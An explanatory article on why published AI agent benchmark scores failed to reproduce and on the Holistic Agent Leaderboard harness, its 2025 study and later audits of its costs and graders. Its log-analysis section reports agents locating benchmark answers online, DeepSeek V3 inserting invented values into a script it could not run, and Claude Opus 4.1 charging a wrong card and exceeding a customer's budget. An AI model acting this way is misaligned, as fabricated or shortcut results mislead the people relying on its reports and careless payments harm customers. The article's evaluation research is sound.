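# Reproducibility of AI agent evaluations and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

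## What went wrong when published agent results were rerun in 2024?

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running code or using a browser. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The main result is usually accuracy, the share of tasks the agent solved. Other researchers build on these results and companies use them to choose between products, so both need the results to be reproducible, meaning that others can obtain them again from the released code and data.

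In 2024 a group at Princeton University reran several well-known agents and could not reproduce many of their published scores, largely because each team had evaluated its agent in its own way (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, *AI Agents That Matter*, 2024). The group called for a standard framework and later built one, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

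### The parts of an agent evaluation

A change to the model, scaffold, environment, evaluation harness or grader can change an agent's score, but a leaderboard usually shows only the agent's name. The scaffold is the prompts, the tools and the control logic that turns the text the model produces into actions and feeds the results back. The environment is whatever those actions change, such as a folder of code or a website. The evaluation harness (hereafter "the harness") is the software that gives the agent its tasks, runs it, logs it and collects the scores. The grader, which is either code or another model, determines whether the agent solved the task. A rollout is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a log is the record of a rollout, with its model calls, actions and results.

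Two benchmarks matter in this section, HumanEval and *WebArena*. Researchers at OpenAI released HumanEval in 2021 to test models. Each of its 164 programming problems describes a Python function, usually with a few example tests (an input and the correct output). The model writes the function, and the grader runs it on additional hidden tests. *WebArena* (2023) was designed for agents. Its 812 tasks use copies of six websites, including Reddit, Wikipedia, GitLab and an online shop, which researchers can host on their own machines. One task asks for the addresses of all US international airports within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls, and another has the agent post a question in a forum about New York City. The grader checks whether the agent reached the goal, regardless of the steps it took.

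Standard software for evaluating models already existed in 2024. HELM, from Stanford University, and LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, give every model the same questions and score the answers the same way. This works because a model benchmark consists of text inputs and text outputs. An agent, however, needs a live environment that its actions change. Its scaffold may have almost any design, and one task can take hundreds of model calls. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the existing frameworks do not suffice for agents.

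### The reruns

The group took its coding agents from the HumanEval leaderboard on Papers With Code, a website that collected reported scores, and kept only those with public code. This excluded AgentCoder, which ranked first, and left LDB and LATS. The group also added Reflexion, which was not on the leaderboard but had a reported score of 91%.

All three agents write a program, test it and try to repair it if it fails. Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again. *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) presents LDB, short for "large language model debugger", which starts from a program written by another system. If the program fails an example test, LDB splits its execution into short blocks and records the values of the variables after each block. It then has a model judge which block is at fault and rewrite the program. LDB repeats this for up to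 ten rounds. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) presents LATS, which builds a tree of candidate programs. LATS has the model write tests, scores each candidate by the share it passes and branches further from the promising ones.

The group ran each agent five times on all 164 problems, using the released code and the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 current in April 2024. It also ran GPT-4 without a scaffold. The models are long out of date, but the faults behind the scores are still of interest.

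| System on HumanEval | Reported (%) | Rerun, mean (%) | Rerun, lowest to highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS with GPT-4 | 94.4 | 88.0 | 82.3 to 91.5 |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 78.7 to 83.5 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5, on Reflexion's programs | 95.1 | 88.9 | 86.6 to 91.5 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5, on GPT-4's programs | 89.6 | 91.0 | 89.0 to 92.1 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5, on GPT-3.5's programs | 82.9 | 80.2 | 78.7 to 82.9 |
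| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 86.0 to 90.9 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 75.0 | 89.6 | 87.8 to 90.9 |

Four of the six published agent scores are higher than the best of five reruns, though Reflexion's is only slightly higher. Plain GPT-4 scored higher in the reruns than in its published result, and the difference was larger than for any agent.

The third row shows how much this can matter. The LDB paper reported 95.1% for LDB started from Reflexion's programs and 75.0% for plain GPT-4, a lead of 20 points, or 33 problems. In the reruns, the agent scored 88.9% and plain GPT-4 scored 89.6%, which put plain GPT-4 ahead by about one problem. About 70% of the change came from the baseline's higher score rather than the agent's lower one.

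The group repeated the exercise with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and got 86.5% for plain GPT-4 and 86.7% for the agent, so newer models do not explain the baseline score. Zhong and colleagues report 87.2% for plain GPT-4 in a later version of their own paper.

The drop in the agent's own accuracy probably has a different cause. The LDB team did not run Reflexion, but debugged programs already stored in Reflexion's public code repository. Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan, in *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, the April 2024 post that first reported the HumanEval reruns, suggest that differences between the stored programs and newly generated ones could account for the gap. They consider the reuse reasonable as a test of debugging. It is misleading only if someone takes 95.1% as the accuracy to expect from running Reflexion and then LDB. The later version of the LDB paper keeps the 95.1%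 and also reports 91.5% for the same stored programs without LDB, so debugging added 3.6 points.

The LDB paper also attributed the stored programs to GPT-3.5, but they came from GPT-4. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, then wrote that GPT-3.5 solves 48.1% of HumanEval alone and up to 95.1% in an agent loop, apparently based on the LDB result. In the reruns, GPT-3.5 solved 73.9% alone and 80.2% with LDB, a gain of about 6 points instead of 47.

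On WebArena, the group examined STeP, which led the leaderboard at the time with 35.8%, and the baseline agent that came with the benchmark. The paper gives no second set of scores for either agent. Its evidence is a list of faults in the code and logs.

### Five root causes

Kapoor and colleagues identify five root causes of the failures and attribute them all to differences between evaluating models and evaluating agents.

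A benchmark usually comes with an evaluation script written for a particular kind of agent. Teams whose agents work differently, or who find a bug in the script, have to write their own, so two scores on the same benchmark may come from different programs. WebArena, for example, had a bug in the code that should log the agent in to its copy of Reddit. That code was unfinished, with a to-do note still in it, and the baseline agent failed the affected tasks without any error message.

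Agent developers had trouble using HumanEval, a benchmark made for models, because three of its 164 problems have no example tests. A model can answer without them, but Reflexion, LDB and LATS need them to know when to try again. The Reflexion team dropped the three problems. The LATS team dropped those and a fourth, although its paper stated that it had used all 164. The LDB team wrote the missing tests itself. Papers With Code then ranked such results in the same list as those of plain models. An agent that solves 146 of 161 problems scores 90.7%, or 89.0% if it fails the other three. That difference is small, but the leaders on a mature benchmark are often no further apart. Dropped problems can also be ones an agent handles badly. In the check with 2023 models, LATS with GPT-3.5 was still running after five hours on one of the problems its developers had left out.

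The third cause is cost, which discourages repeated runs. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, has over 2,000 tasks, and SWE-Agent's developers allowed it to spend up to $4 on each. One full run could cost more than $8,000, and teams rarely published error bars. In the reruns, the same LATS code with the same model scored anywhere from 82.3% to 91.5%, so a single run of such an agent cannot establish a lead of two or three points. Evaluation costs are lower now but still not trivial. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer web benchmark, lists model fees between $166 and about $800 for one evaluation of 300 tasks, so five runs of one agent would cost roughly $830 to $4,000.

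The environment an agent is tested in can make its results depend on the order of the tasks, a problem that model benchmarks do not have. Evaluators normally assume that order makes no difference. But WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user may post, so if an agent does the posting tasks one after another, the site starts to reject its posts and the agent fails tasks it could have done. The limit affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in STeP's evaluation and 2 of the 129 in the baseline agent's.

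The last cause is bugs, which are easy to introduce when every team writes its own evaluation code. In one STeP rollout, the agent had to find a forum about Pittsburgh and ask where new drivers could practise. It filled in the form, hit the posting limit, and stopped, correctly explaining that it could not post, but the log records a success. STeP's developers had also removed eight tasks, for reasons the group could not establish. Since the posting limit lowers STeP's score and the false successes raise it, the published 35.8% could be too high or too low. A later release, WebArena-Verified, has audited tasks and deterministic graders, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). The LATS team had graded some HumanEval programs on only some of the hidden tests, so faulty programs could pass. The group measured the effect at about 3 points, nearly half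 the gap between the reported score and the rerun.

### Why the group also asked for costs

Even a score that everyone can reproduce may mislead about what produced it. Models answer differently from one call to the next, so an agent that simply tries more often will solve more problems, at a price. To see how far this alone would go, Kapoor and colleagues built three baselines with hardly any scaffold:

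- Retry calls GPT-4 up to five times, stopping as soon as a program passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but gradually raises the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model and moves to more expensive ones only when a program fails.

None of them uses the hidden tests to decide whether to try again.

The warming baseline solved 93.2% of HumanEval for $2.45. The most accurate agent, a version of LDB that used GPT-4 throughout, solved 93.3% for $6.36, and the difference in accuracy is not significant. LDB's developers had not tested that version. LATS with GPT-4 solved 88.0% for $134.50, about 55 times the cost of warming. None of the papers introducing these agents had reported run costs as a main result, and the group knew of none that had compared its agent with baselines like warming.

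Hence the demand that evaluators publish cost next to accuracy. The group's way of presenting the two is the cost-accuracy frontier (economists would call it a Pareto frontier): the set of agents that no other agent, or mix of agents, beats on both cost and accuracy. The mixing matters. Suppose a user sends each problem to agent A with probability p and to agent B otherwise. If the agents cost c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> and have accuracies a<sub>A</sub> and a<sub>B</sub>, the expected results are

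cost = p·c<sub>A</sub> + (1 − p)·c<sub>B</sub>

accuracy = p·a<sub>A</sub> + (1 − p)·a<sub>B</sub>

so every point on the straight line between two agents is available to anyone who has both. Plain GPT-4, with 89.6% for $1.93, is off the frontier for this reason. Sending 70% of the problems to warming and 30% to escalation (85.0% for $0.27) gives about 90.7% for $1.80. Prices change, of course, and the group therefore wants evaluators to publish the amount of text going into and out of the model as well, so that a later reader can work out the cost afresh.

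The baselines' implications for scaffolds are less certain. The 2024 version of *AI Agents That Matter* reported a lack of evidence that planning, reflection and debugging were behind the gains on HumanEval. The peer-reviewed version (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) more mildly describes a lack of clarity. It adds that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, outperformed the earlier GPT-4o with retries and reflection, even after allowing for the computation each used. HumanEval also favors retrying because its problems are short, most come with tests that show when to stop, and the models had probably met many of them in training. Harder programming tasks could well reward a better scaffold.

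### How far the evidence goes

Five papers and two benchmarks are a small sample. The group also chose agents from near the top of the rankings, where scores are more likely to have benefited from luck, so some drop on rerunning should be expected even if the original work was faultless. LDB's score on GPT-4's programs rose, however, from a reported 89.6% to 91.0%, and the reported figure was within the range of the five reruns.

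The LATS comparison is also uncertain because the LATS developers had not published all their settings, and the group had to ask for them. Based on that correspondence, the group let LATS try three candidates at each branching, but a later version of the LATS paper gives five. In that version, Zhou and colleagues report 92.7% on all 164 problems, which is lower than their original 94.4% but still above the best of the group's five runs. Perhaps the extra candidates explain the remaining gap, but the original paper doesn't give enough detail to tell, which is itself a failure of reproducibility.

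None of this restores LDB's 20-point lead over plain GPT-4, which disappeared with two different generations of models. The dropped problems, partial grading and false successes also remain, because they do not depend on the results of a rerun.

### Who should fix it

Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark developers mainly responsible, rather than the teams that build agents. They argue that the root causes are problems of standardization, and that benchmark developers should set the standards. They reason similarly about shortcuts. STeP scored highly on WebArena because it used hand-written rules for the kinds of task in the benchmark. To find a user's profile, for example, it added a fixed ending to the web address. Such a score may be reproducible but still be a poor predictor of how the agent would do on other websites. Benchmark developers can guard against this by holding back some tasks,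 which is much easier than inspecting every new agent.

The verdict fits the missing example tests and the posting limit. It fits the LATS evaluation less well. HumanEval did not require anyone to drop a fourth problem without mention or to grade on only part of the tests, although a script suited to the agent would have left less room for either. The group also partly blames leaderboard sites such as Papers With Code, which should rank results together only if the same method produced them.

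The developers of LDB and LATS acknowledged the errors and said they would correct their papers. The group could find the errors only because the developers had published their code. *New paper* (2024), the group's announcement of its paper, cites this practice of sharing code as a reason to expect agent evaluation to improve quickly.

Open code lets others find such faults after publication. To prevent them, the group wanted a common framework that produces standardized results for agents, as HELM and LM Evaluation Harness do for models. *AI Agents That Matter* leaves building it to future work, but Kapoor and colleagues had already written in the April post that they were working on it.

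## How does the Holistic Agent Leaderboard run an evaluation, and what did it find?

The Princeton group's promised framework became HAL, which combines a shared harness with a public leaderboard listing cost next to accuracy. The group published its first large study in October 2025, and the peer-reviewed version appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

### One task from start to finish

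CORE-Bench Hard, one of HAL's benchmarks, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper using the paper's code. The agent has to install the software the code needs, run the code, read the output and figures, and write a file with its answers to a set of questions.

A developer enters a scaffold by supplying a single Python function, `run(input)`. The harness passes the task to this function, which returns the agent's responses. A team with an unusual agent therefore no longer has to write its own evaluation script. The benchmark provides the task data, any files the agent needs and the scoring rule. It also sets the list of tasks, so a scaffold's developer cannot leave out awkward problems, as two teams had done with HumanEval.

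Kapoor and colleagues modified published scaffolds when fitting them behind this function, so that they would work with more models and would not fail silently. The harness itself requires no changes to an agent's code, according to Princeton University's *About HAL*. Because of the modifications, a HAL score applies to HAL's version of a scaffold, which may differ from the one its developers released.

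The harness can run the agent in three places: directly on the user's computer, in a Docker container (an isolated package of software with fixed versions), or on a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The first is meant for development. In the other two, each task gets its own container or machine, so files that an agent leaves behind cannot affect the next task. This removes one way that task order can change a score, but WebArena's posting limit would remain if all the agents still used the same copy of the website. The harness also keeps the agent separate from the benchmark's own code, because that code often needs old versions of libraries that clash with the scaffold's.

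While the agent works, its requests to the model go through LiteLLM, a library that translates them into each provider's format, so the same scaffold can run with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek. Weave, a logging tool from Weights & Biases, records each model call along with its task, its settings and the number of tokens, the word fragments that providers bill for. HAL calculates the cost from the token counts and the providers' prices. The group releases the logs for others to study but encrypts them to keep automated scrapers from spreading the benchmarks' contents.

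When the function returns, the harness copies out the results, shuts down the machine and runs the benchmark's grader, which compares the agent's answers with the known ones. A single command starts this whole process and updates the leaderboard at the end. HAL uses the same evaluation code for every agent on a benchmark to prevent the bugs that arose when each team wrote its own.

HAL did less about cost than about the other root causes. Running an evaluation on hundreds of machines in parallel cuts the time from weeks to hours, but the model fees stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues could afford only a single run for most of their evaluations, so most HAL scores still lack error bars.

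### What the harness cannot hold fixed

The harness has no control over the models, which run on their providers' computers. On the day DeepSeek released a new version of its R1 model, the provider Together AI began serving it under the old version's name. An evaluator who tested "DeepSeek R1" before and after that day would have unknowingly tested two different models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various providers, could by default send one request to a copy of a model stored in 4-bit numbers and the next to an 8-bit copy. The 4-bit copy uses less memory but can give different answers.

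Providers also change which settings their models accept. OpenAI removed `stop` from o3 and o4-mini, which broke several scaffolds that relied on it. Evaluators can freeze their library versions to keep old results comparable, but frozen libraries may not support new models. LiteLLM, for example, recognized OpenAI's reasoning models by a pattern in their names, and GPT-5's name did not match.

A provider may also refuse requests that come too fast, which is more likely when runs are parallel. If the scaffold does not retry, it may return no answer, and the grader records a failure unrelated to the agent's ability.

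Online Mind2Web, one of HAL's benchmarks, adds another source of variation because its tasks use 136 live websites, which change over time. Someone who repeats a HAL evaluation with the same command can therefore get a different score even if the harness works perfectly.

### The 2025 study

The study covers nine models, nine benchmarks and 21,730 rollouts, and cost about $40,000, or just under $2 per rollout. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI; Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic; V3 and R1 from DeepSeek; and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. The group ran three of the models at two levels of reasoning effort. Newer models have since overtaken all nine, and HAL has paused adding more, so the results describe agents from 2025 rather than current ones.

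Kapoor and colleagues chose the benchmarks from 30 candidates. The costs in the table are averages for one run of one agent.

| Domain | Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks used | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on live websites | 300 | $452 |
| Web navigation | AssistantBench | Answers questions that take minutes of browsing | 33 | $120 |
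| Web navigation | GAIA | Answers questions by search and reasoning | 165 | $368 |
| Scientific research | CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published results from their code | 45 | $109 |
| Scientific research | ScienceAgentBench | Analyzes and plots research data | 102 | $13 |
| Scientific research | SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | $203 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs real software faults | 50 | $326 |
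| Software engineering | USACO | Solves programming-olympiad problems | 307 | $79 |
| Customer service | TAU-bench Airline | Changes bookings for a simulated customer | 50 | $49 |

All HAL costs in this section, including these, are as first published, and many are too high. HAL had counted some model responses twice, according to an October 2026 notice on Princeton University's *Online Mind2Web* page. An outside audit reported in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that some costs were overstated more than others. The error can therefore also distort comparisons between agents.

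Before HAL, such comparisons were hardly possible. Only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these model configurations with the same scaffold. A model could therefore score higher simply because it had a better scaffold.

### More reasoning, more money, more accuracy?

In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting did not raise accuracy, even though developers often expect a model to do better if it reasons for longer before it acts. The group tested four models, plus Claude Sonnet 4 on Online Mind2Web. It kept the scaffold and benchmark the same in each comparison and changed only the reasoning setting.

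With higher effort, accuracy fell in 17 of the 36 comparisons, stayed the same in four and rose in 15. These results do not support the stronger claim in the study's abstract, which describes higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs." The two largest falls, of 22 and 12 points, are from TAU-bench Airline, where Liu later found that HAL had left about half of the general scaffold's rollouts ungraded. Without that benchmark's three comparisons, there are 14 falls, four ties and 15 rises.

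Chance could account for many of these changes. If an agent solves half of 50 tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points, and many of the changes were smaller than that. "High" effort was also a modest amount for the Claude models: LiteLLM's default allowed them 4,096 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI does not publish the corresponding figure for its models. The results are good evidence against assuming that a higher setting always helps, but weak evidence that reasoning does harm.

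Spending more on a model did not reliably improve accuracy. The most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, o4-mini at low effort and Claude Opus 4.1 both solved 54% of the tasks with the same scaffold, at listed costs of $259 and $1,790. Part of that gap may be an artifact, because HAL calculated costs at full price even for text the scaffold had cached, which providers bill at a discount.

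Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, for seven benchmarks. It was cheap for what it achieved, but it sometimes achieved very little. On ScienceAgentBench, it solved 12.8% of the tasks for $0.19, while o3 solved 33.3% for $11.69. The lower price would not help a user who needs the harder tasks done.

The price of o3 had fallen by 80% since its release, so Kapoor and colleagues also drew the frontier using tokens instead of dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 ran on eight benchmarks and was on the token frontier for three of them, but on the dollar frontier for one. It used tokens fairly efficiently, but each token was expensive.

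A model's rank on one benchmark was only a limited guide to its rank on another. The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.46, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. For AssistantBench and CORE-Bench Hard, it was 0.07.

### How much the scaffold matters

The study's best-known cost comparison comes from Online Mind2Web. GPT-5 with SeeAct, a scaffold that works from screenshots, solved 42.3% of the tasks for $171. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use, a browser automation scaffold, solved 40.0% for $1,577, about nine times as much. If the double counting affected only one of these two runs, the true cost ratio could be as low as 4.6 or as high as 18.

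Kapoor and colleagues present this as an effect of the scaffold, but the two agents also use different models. Comparisons within one model are more informative:

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% for $171 | 32.0% for $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% for $246 | 40.0% for $1,577 |

SeeAct was much cheaper with both models, but it was more accurate only with GPT-5. Among the other models, Claude models generally scored higher with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct, though GPT-4.1 was an exception. Neither scaffold was better for every model, so a leaderboard that tests every model with a single scaffold will favor the models that work best with that scaffold.

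The group also wrote a general scaffold, the HAL Generalist Agent, to test whether scaffolds built for one benchmark are worth the effort. It has web search, a browser, a file editor and tools for running code, and takes up to 200 steps per task. The benchmark's own scaffold beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, and the specialized SWE-Agent beat it in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons, based on the listed costs.

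With SWE-Agent, o3 solved 46% of the SWE-bench tasks, but with the general scaffold it solved none. GPT-4.1 fell from 44% to 2%, while Claude Opus 4.1 lost only 12 points. A fall to nearly zero seems more likely to come from a fault in how the model and scaffold work together than from the scaffold being general-purpose.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that task-specific scaffolds "consistently outperform" the general one, but the results in their appendix show a clear lead that is not consistent. Specialized scaffolds won 30 of 40 comparisons across all four benchmarks, including all seven on ScienceAgentBench. On GAIA, the general scaffold won six of nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high effort scored 64.2% there with the general scaffold and 35.8% with Open Deep Research, a scaffold made for web research, at a similar cost. The group left GAIA out of the main comparison because it had not run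 every model with both scaffolds.

Two or three scaffolds may also be too few to represent a whole class. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which reuses HAL's data, cites the small number of scaffolds per benchmark as a limitation. A result from December 2025 supports this concern. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench Hard with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, than with the benchmark's own scaffold. They now list Claude Code in first place on that benchmark.

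### Reading the logs with Docent

A score does not show how an agent reached its answer, and 21,730 logs are too many for people to read. The group used Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, to have GPT-5 read a sample of 2,184 logs and flag those that fit a written description, called a rubric. The sample came from four benchmarks: AssistantBench, CORE-Bench Hard, SciCode and TAU-bench Airline.

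The rubrics cover six kinds of behavior: breaking an instruction, misusing a tool, correcting an error, checking a result, running into a barrier in the environment and taking a shortcut. Each benchmark has its own version. On AssistantBench, for example, an agent counts as having checked its result if it confirms the key facts with a second, independent source before it answers. The group started from simple questions and refined them, usually into a decision tree in ordinary language.

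Members of the group checked the flags by reading some of the flagged logs themselves. They agreed with 87% of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 on TAU-bench, and all 31 flags for checking a result on CORE-Bench Hard. These figures measure precision, the share of flags that are correct, but not how many cases Docent missed. The published check covers only three rubrics and omits those for shortcuts and environment barriers.

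Through the TAU-bench logs, the group found a serious fault in the benchmark's own "few-shot" scaffold, which gives the model worked examples. Some of those examples were tasks from the test itself. The group withdrew that scaffold's results and left TAU-bench out of the statistics on behavior, which use the remaining 1,634 logs.

On AssistantBench, Docent identified eight cases, about 2% of the roughly 400 rollouts, in which an agent found the correct answer online, either in the benchmark's dataset on the Hugging Face website or in a research paper. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes one case in which the dataset appeared in a web search and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went to the page. In two of the three examples that the study describes in detail, the agent found the answer but went on without using it, although the abstract describes agents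 searching for the benchmark "instead of solving a task." Nothing prevented an agent from copying the answer, so the scores were at risk, but these cases do not show that copying was common.

Agents also made up results or found answers without running the code. On CORE-Bench Hard, DeepSeek V3 could not get a paper's script to run, so it edited the file and put in invented values. In another rollout, o4-mini read a graph's axis label from the code instead of running the code to produce the graph. An answer obtained that way can be correct, and would then count as a successful reproduction.

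In one run of TAU-bench, which simulates customers and payments, Claude Opus 4.1 paid for a booking with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the payment. At high effort, the same model charged $2,010 to a customer whose budget was $1,000. A benchmark gives such an agent the same zero as one that declines to act, although the difference would matter greatly to a real airline. All eight published examples come from the withdrawn few-shot scaffold. The study does not report how often agents made such mistakes, and the rate might differ with another scaffold.

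**Checking and correcting.** Agents that checked their results succeeded more often on all three remaining benchmarks, by between 13% and 87% in relative terms. Easier tasks may simply leave more room for checking, so the group also fitted a regression that allowed for differences between tasks, models and benchmarks. It gave an odds ratio of 1.87 for checking. Kirgis describes agents that check as nearly twice as likely to succeed, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. For a task with a 30% chance of success,

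odds = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43

0.43 × 1.87 ≈ 0.80, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80 / 1.80 ≈ 44%.

That would be an increase of about half, and the regression still cannot prove that the checking caused it.

**Barriers in the environment.** When agents failed, they had often met an obstacle such as a crashed browser, a missing file or a software package they could not install. This happened in 56% of failed runs on AssistantBench, compared with 2% of successful runs. The corresponding figures were 44% and 28% on SciCode, and 40% and 11% on CORE-Bench Hard. The gap on AssistantBench is partly due to its rubric, which flags only runs that ended without a final answer.

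Conflicting instructions also caused failures. AssistantBench instructs agents to return a blank answer if they cannot find the information, whereas the Browser-Use scaffold instructs them to return an answer and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some agents followed the scaffold and gave explanations of why they had no answer, which the grader marked as wrong answers. Each set of instructions is reasonable alone, but HAL's separation of scaffold and benchmark did not prevent the conflict because each still supplies its own instructions.

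If these obstacles caused many of the failures, the scores on these benchmarks understate what the models could do. The logs don't show how many they caused, because an agent that got past a crashed browser might still have failed at the next step. To find out, the group would have had to save each rollout's state at the point of failure, fix the fault and let the agent continue, but it didn't have the computing budget to do this.

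## Did a shared harness make HAL's own numbers right?

A shared harness stops teams from scoring the same benchmark in different ways, but a fault in the harness or in the benchmark code it runs can distort many agents' results at once. HAL had both kinds of fault. Its team found and published several, and an outside researcher found three more in 2026.

### Faults that came with a benchmark

HAL's team withdrew a few-shot scaffold from TAU-bench Airline because its examples included test tasks. The scaffold came from the benchmark's official code repository. Kapoor and colleagues report that the team had spent about $1,000 on runs with it before they found the leak through log analysis. A notice on HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page dates the removal to December 8, 2025. The leaderboard now uses Tool Calling, another scaffold written for TAU-bench.

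The leak would have been hard to detect from accuracy alone. Liu, who later reanalyzed HAL's logs, gives scores for nine models that ran with both scaffolds. Five scored higher with the leaking scaffold and four scored lower. GPT-4.1 scored 51% with it and 29% with Tool Calling, but DeepSeek V3 scored 22% with it and 38% with Tool Calling.

Many of the tasks were faulty too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied 13 models they had run on TAU-bench Airline with HAL's harness. They looked for tasks that agents almost never solved, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They then had two models judge whether each result deserved a pass, and checked the flagged tasks by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. The expected actions in nine tasks contradicted the airline policy the agent had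 to follow. Eight tasks gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. A newer HAL page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, gives the number of faulty tasks as 24.

Removing the 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent would solve five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since the two halves of the benchmark are the same size, the agents must have averaged about 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6% on the faulty half. Part of the rise comes from how the team found those tasks, because low scores were one of the signs it used. But another group had independently reported many of the same errors, and running every agent on the same harness does not correct a wrong answer key.

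### Does a fixed scaffold understate a model?

In November 2025 HAL's team tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark in which agents reproduce published results. The model solved 42.2% of the tasks with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better with Claude Code. The team confirmed this within days, measuring 77.8% (Kapoor, 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*).

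The grader was also too strict. To allow for rounding and noise, the benchmark's developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval. If the three results have mean m and standard deviation s, the usual interval is

m ± 4.30 · s · √(1 + 1/3).

When all three runs give the same number, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value. The grader then rejects an answer that differs only in the last decimal place. Some other tasks had more than one valid interpretation. The team read Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks, accepted them all, and dropped a ninth task because its data was no longer online. This brought the score to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The faults had been harder to notice when the best agents solved only about 20% of tasks. The leaderboard gives a manually checked score only for this agent,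 so 77.8% is the fairer figure to compare with the others.

Three other Claude models also ran with both scaffolds:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 beats the newer Opus 4.5 by 9 points with CORE-Agent but loses to it by 36 points with Claude Code. This supports a common objection that leaderboards such as HAL can understate some models' performance by testing every model with one fixed scaffold.

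Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Neither explanation fits Sonnet 4 well. It gained 14 points with Claude Code, even though it is older than the 4.5 series and did worse than Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent. Each score comes from one run of 45 tasks, so the smaller differences in the table may be partly due to chance.

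Developers' own scaffolds do not always outperform others. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, compares scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can typically complete. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 did better than METR's default scaffolds, one of which simply lets the model act, see the result and act again. Opus 4.5 evidently did not need Claude Code for those tasks, so CORE-Agent may just have suited it badly.

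The Center for AI Safety got a different result in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The GPT-5.4 models it tested solved more software tasks with Codex than with Terminus 2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. The gap was 4 points for the full model and 15 for the smallest version. But two Claude models did about as well with Terminus 2 as in Anthropic's reports, or slightly better.

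HAL's answer to the objection is that it reports the scaffold as a separate variable. Each row names both a scaffold and a model, so 42.2% was a valid result for Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, and the Claude Code result could be added as another row. But this helps only if someone runs the better scaffold. Before Carlini did, the only other scaffold listed for Opus 4.5 on HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page was the general one, which scored at most 33%, so a reader would reasonably have concluded that 42% was close to the model's limit.

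The team had assumed that models and scaffolds were independent enough to test every model with the same scaffold. After this case, it considered choosing scaffolds to suit particular models. That would better estimate what each model can do, but differences between models could again come from their scaffolds. To both estimate each model's ability and compare models without this problem, a leaderboard needs some runs with tailored scaffolds and others with a shared one.

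### Costs counted twice

Yangze Liu of Shandong University checked whether HAL's code had calculated its numbers correctly. Liu decrypted HAL's published logs with the HAL team's own script and recalculated costs and scores from the individual entries, which required no new agent runs or model calls. Liu found three errors, all of which had produced plausible numbers without an error message.

The first error is in the costs. A scaffold often calls a model through a wrapper library, which then calls the provider's software. HAL's logging tool, Weave, records both calls, with the second nested inside the first, and both entries contain the same response and token counts. HAL's code added up all entries, so it counted the cost of that response twice. A correct total would use only the top-level entries.

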